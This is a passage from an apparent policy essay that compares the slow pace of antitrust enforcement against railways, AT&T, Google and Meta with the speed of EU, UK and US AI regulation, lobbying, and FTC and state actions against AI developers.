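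The US Interstate Commerce Commission could order a railway to stop breaking the law, but the railway could ignore the order until a court enforced it. In 1897, the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. In another case that year, the Court read the rule against charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line so narrowly that railways could mostly disregard it. By a widely quoted count, the commission lost 15 of its 16 cases in the Supreme Court between 1887 and 1905.

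The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates after a complaint. Its orders took effect unless a court suspended them, so delays in court, which had always helped the railways, now usually helped their customers. In 1911, the commission refused the railways' requests for general rate increases. Some historians think these refusals left the railways short of investment.

The railways also found the commission useful. In 1892, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became US attorney general the following year, advised a client not to try to abolish it, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". In 1935, Congress put trucking under the same commission, which then restricted the entry of new trucking companies for decades.

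### The telephone monopoly

In 1913, AT&T, the company behind the Bell telephone system, settled an antitrust dispute by agreeing to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and stop buying direct competitors without permission. But it didn't have to connect its local network to a rival's in the same town. In 1921, Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if regulators approved them, and by the 1930s Bell had around four-fifths of American telephones.

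The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department relied on Bell for weapons work and urged against breaking up the company. The 1956 decree that settled the case let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to stay out of most other businesses, including computers, and license its existing patents free of charge.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the decree didn't affect. Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies. But the increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies still bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric,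 so an inventor with a better telephone exchange had almost nobody to sell it to.

Open-weight models and forced sharing of technology may have similar limits. They could increase competition a lot where newcomers can reach customers, but much less where the leading company also controls the app store or cloud those customers use.

The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% that year to just over half by the mid-1990s. Calls became much cheaper, though changes in the fees for connecting them explain part of this. The seven regional companies created by the break-up later began merging with one another, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

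### Google's search engine

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over contracts that paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make Google their default search engine. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) describes the main remedies that he chose in September 2025:

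- Google can't sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or two AI products, Google Assistant and the Gemini app.
- It has to share some of its data on web pages and users' clicks with qualified competitors.
- It has to supply those competitors with search results for five years, for up to 40% of their queries in the first year.

Google can still pay to be the default search engine, as long as the deal isn't exclusive and lasts no more than a year. Judge Mehta also refused to make Google sell Chrome. He thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", and found that Google owed much of its position to lawful advantages such as better search results.

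US antitrust law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, but not simply to have one. This limits what the law can do about dependence. In the driver example, automation eliminated the driver's other options without any action by the firm, so he would have no case.

ChatGPT appeared two years after the Justice Department sued Google. Lima-Strong's *Google Dodges Breakup in Landmark Antitrust Ruling Over Its Search Engine* quotes Judge Mehta as saying that the case had become as much about keeping Google's dominance from carrying over into generative AI as about search. The court therefore extended its remedies to a product that didn't exist when the case began, which is encouraging.

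But the remedies have been slow to arrive. On 30 October 2026, nearly a year after his final order, Mehta was concerned that preparations were still taking so long (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). In November, the committee of experts overseeing the remedies was still advising him on whether AI companies could receive Google's search results, and it thought they could (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026).

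Both sides have appealed, and the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states that joined the case want the court to ban Google from paying for default placement. Otherwise, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

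Google lost a second case, over the tools that websites use to sell advertising. The Justice Department had asked the judge, Leonie Brinkema, to make Google sell its advertising exchange. In September 2026, she instead ordered the company to work with competing tools and let websites export their data, under six years of supervision, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

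Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges found Google had broken the law and then let it keep its competitive weapons. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. It is too early to tell whether he is right about the effect, because competitors have barely begun to use the remedies. But there is reason to worry, because sharing Bell's patents achieved little in the market where Bell still controlled the customers.

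### Why the government lost to Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sued Facebook in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had allowed those purchases in 2012 and 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC on 18 November 2025.

The FTC had to prove that Meta, Facebook's parent company, still had a monopoly, whatever power it had held in the past. It argued that Meta competed mainly with Snapchat, in a market for keeping up with friends and family. Judge Boasberg found that this no longer described how people used Meta's apps. Posts from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They mostly watched videos from strangers, as people do on TikTok and YouTube. When TikTok briefly shut down in the US in January 2025, many of its users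 turned to Meta's apps. Once TikTok counted as a competitor, Meta's share of the market was too small for a monopoly.

This is persuasive evidence of how people spend their spare time, but a poor measure of how easily they can leave. Someone who is bored with Instagram can watch YouTube instead, but can't use it to reach a WhatsApp group. The students in the experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues also had YouTube, and many still used services they would have paid to shut down.

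The delay probably hurt the FTC as well. TikTok didn't exist when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, so a challenge then would have concerned a very different market. The FTC's appeal is due for argument in January.

### European rules that don't need a lawsuit

The European Union's Digital Markets Act was supposed to avoid such delays. Since March 2024, companies the European Commission has named as "gatekeepers" have had to follow a fixed list of rules, such as not ranking their own services above competitors'. The Commission doesn't have to prove a practice harmed competition, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

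In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or accept advertising based on their personal data. Apple changed its terms for developers, and Meta agreed to offer advertising that uses less personal data.

On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results and €430 million for restricting app developers, according to SMARTmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*. Together, the fines equal about a day's revenue for Google's parent company, which took in just over $400 billion in 2025. If Google doesn't comply, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day of delay. That could come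 to around $20 billion a year, which gives Google a much stronger incentive to comply than the fines do.

Google has begun to change its search results and its fees for developers, and the Commission is still deciding whether these changes are enough. Google says it has had to remove useful features, such as live prices for hotels and flights. That could be a loss to users, though Google has an interest in complying in a way that makes the law unpopular.

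From January 2027, competing search engines and AI chatbots will also be able to license Google's search data. The Commission's decision gives them five years of access at cost-based prices, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has been slower to reach cloud computing. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds don't meet its automatic thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), although together they have 55% of the European market. The European Commission began investigating them in November 2025 and provisionally decided in June 2026 that both should be gatekeepers. Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to finish in November. In December, the decision was still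 a few weeks away, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. The companies would have six months to comply after the decision.

Britain's competition regulator can write rules for individual companies. It gave itself that power over Google's search business in October 2025 and imposed its first rule in June 2026, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026). The rules cover the AI answers that appear in search results, but not yet Google's separate Gemini assistant.

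### Comparing legal time with AI time

| Case | First step | First strong remedy | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway rates | Law, 1887 | Power to set maximum rates, 1906 | 19 years |
| Bell's patents | Lawsuit, 1949 | Free licences, 1956 | 7 years |
| Bell's break-up | Lawsuit, 1974 | Separation, 1984 | 9 years |
| Google search, US | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Remedies decision, September 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
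| Google advertising, US | Lawsuit, January 2023 | Remedies decision, September 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| Meta, US | Lawsuit, December 2020 | None; the FTC lost in November 2025 | No remedy after 4 years 11 months |
| Google search, EU | Investigation, March 2024 | Fine and order, July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| Google search, UK | Investigation, January 2025 | First rule, June 2026 | 1 year 5 months |

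The newer systems are clearly faster, but AI is faster still. By the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. In the 17 months that the British regulator needed, it would fall by more than three-quarters. In the 59 months that the American search case took to reach a remedy, it would fall by a factor of about 166:

2^(59/8) ≈ 166

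A remedy aimed at whichever company had the best AI model in 2020 would have been useless by 2025. But dominance at some other layers of the industry lasts much longer. Google handled about 90% of American searches for years before the lawsuit, and it still handles more than 90% of British ones. Even a slow legal check can therefore help people who depend on a search engine, an app store or a cloud provider, though they may have to put up with bad terms for years first.

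### What the new AI laws cover

AI laws could work faster than court cases, because companies must comply before anyone has proved harm. Most of the new laws address dangerous models, and few would stop a company from raising prices or cutting off people's access to its services.

| Law | Main requirement | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Mainly safety |
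| EU AI Act, banned uses | No emotion recognition at work or in schools, with narrow exceptions; no seriously harmful manipulation | Some abuses of power |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Safety |
| California's monopolization law, enforceable from 2027 | No unlawful monopolies, including by dominant buyers | Abuse of market power |
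| Illinois's audit law | Audits of developers' safety measures | Safety |
| Illinois's employment rules, in force since January 2026 | Employers can't use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it | Employers' power over workers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Safety |

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2.1 billion at its current rate of revenue. California's safety law caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

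The Commission could therefore use these rules to force a developer to withdraw a model that might help someone build a weapon, but not to act against a developer that tripled the price of a safe model.

Other parts of the AI Act cover AI that affects people's rights, for example in hiring. Marciniak points out that some organisations will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such systems. But EU legislators have postponed the duties for these uses until December 2027 at the earliest.

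California's monopolization law could be more relevant to the driver. The state's older antitrust law mostly dealt with agreements between companies, while this one covers companies that dominate a market as buyers, and an app can be the main buyer of drivers' work. Drivers would still have to show that the firm had done something unlawful to get or keep its position.

Competition law can also hinder safety. On 18 September 2026, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to Legal 500. They cited Dario Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' support for it. The plaintiffs acknowledge that AI may be dangerous. If they won, companies might need a new law to let them pause together.

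### How companies and politicians weaken the checks

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024, covering AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed it before it took effect and then removed much of its content. According to MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, they removed a duty of care, a ban on algorithmic discrimination and a requirement to assess the effects of such systems.

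MacCleery, who has worked on safety and consumer regulation for 25 years, reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law. That doesn't prove the lobbying weakened it, since the governor, Jared Polis, already had doubts about the law when he signed it. But applicants often don't know that software rejected them, so they are unlikely to lobby for stronger rules.

The federal government can also try to override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override those laws. A single national standard would be easier for companies, especially small ones, to follow, but this proposal offered little in place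 of the state laws. According to MacCleery, it urged Congress to shield developers from liability and not to create a new regulator.

Even a law that survives needs people who can enforce it. The US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to evaluate advanced models, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that legislators will ask how recent changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. Marciniak argues that outside researchers often lack the computing power to check companies' claims about their best models. An agency that borrows computing power from the company it is investigating could have trouble staying independent.

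Regulators may also have to rely on a company's own figures. Businesses that license Google's European search data will have to pass external audits, but *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nobody outside Google will audit the costs it bases its prices on. DuckDuckGo competes with Google and so has an interest in complaining, but its objection is reasonable, because a company that overstated its costs could make the data too expensive to be useful.

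Governments also depend on the companies in more ordinary ways. The European Commission runs its offices on Microsoft's software while deciding whether to regulate Microsoft's cloud. In March 2024, the EU's data protection supervisor found that the Commission's use of this software broke data protection rules. The Commission changed the arrangements but kept using the software, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato asks whether Europe can effectively govern technologies whose main infrastructure lies largely outside its control. This worry also applies to countries with their own suppliers, as the Defense Department's support for Bell in the 1950s shows.

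Leading companies may also lobby for rules that keep newcomers out, as Vipra and Korinek warned. In late November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory audits and a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The railways' experience with trucking makes this a serious concern. But California's safety law puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a law can regulate the largest companies without burdening the others.

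### Congress after the elections

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from 3 January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto with everyone voting would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

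That makes a broad federal law unlikely before 2029, but also makes Congress less likely to override state laws. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the strictest state laws will keep setting the standard for companies. The main bill under discussion, the FRONTIER Act, may now override only state laws that are weaker than it. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's task force can continue its work without Congress's approval.

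In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, however, Londono (2026) hopes the likely veto will push legislators toward lighter rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

Congressional committees can investigate companies without the president's agreement. House Democrats have asked five leading AI developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The companies can refuse, but from January the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. Committees can't fine a company or change its contracts, but their hearings can uncover documents that regulators and courts later use.

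### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has gone further than Congress. In October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand exceeded 50 pages and that the agency plans to question senior executives under oath.

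The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that breaks a public promise to its customers may be breaking the law, even if the promise would otherwise have no legal force. But the agency usually can't seek fines under this power unless the company has violated an earlier order. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year.

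State attorneys general can bring their own cases. Eight sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. California sued separately in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. These suits matter partly because the FTC has become less independent of the White House. It has five seats, but Trump dismissed both Democrats in 2025, and it now has only two members, both Republicans. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes.

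The FTC may soon face a clearer case of dependence. Google plans to let schools keep its search engine for their pupils only if they accept its built-in AI features. In November, 37 House Democrats asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Chris Mufarrige, whom Trump has nominated to the FTC, told senators in December that the agency was taking the matter very seriously (Boursorama, *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*). He suggested that Google might be violating a children's privacy law. Antitrust law can also forbid a dominant company from tying two products together, but such a case could take so long that some of the pupils would leave school before it ended.
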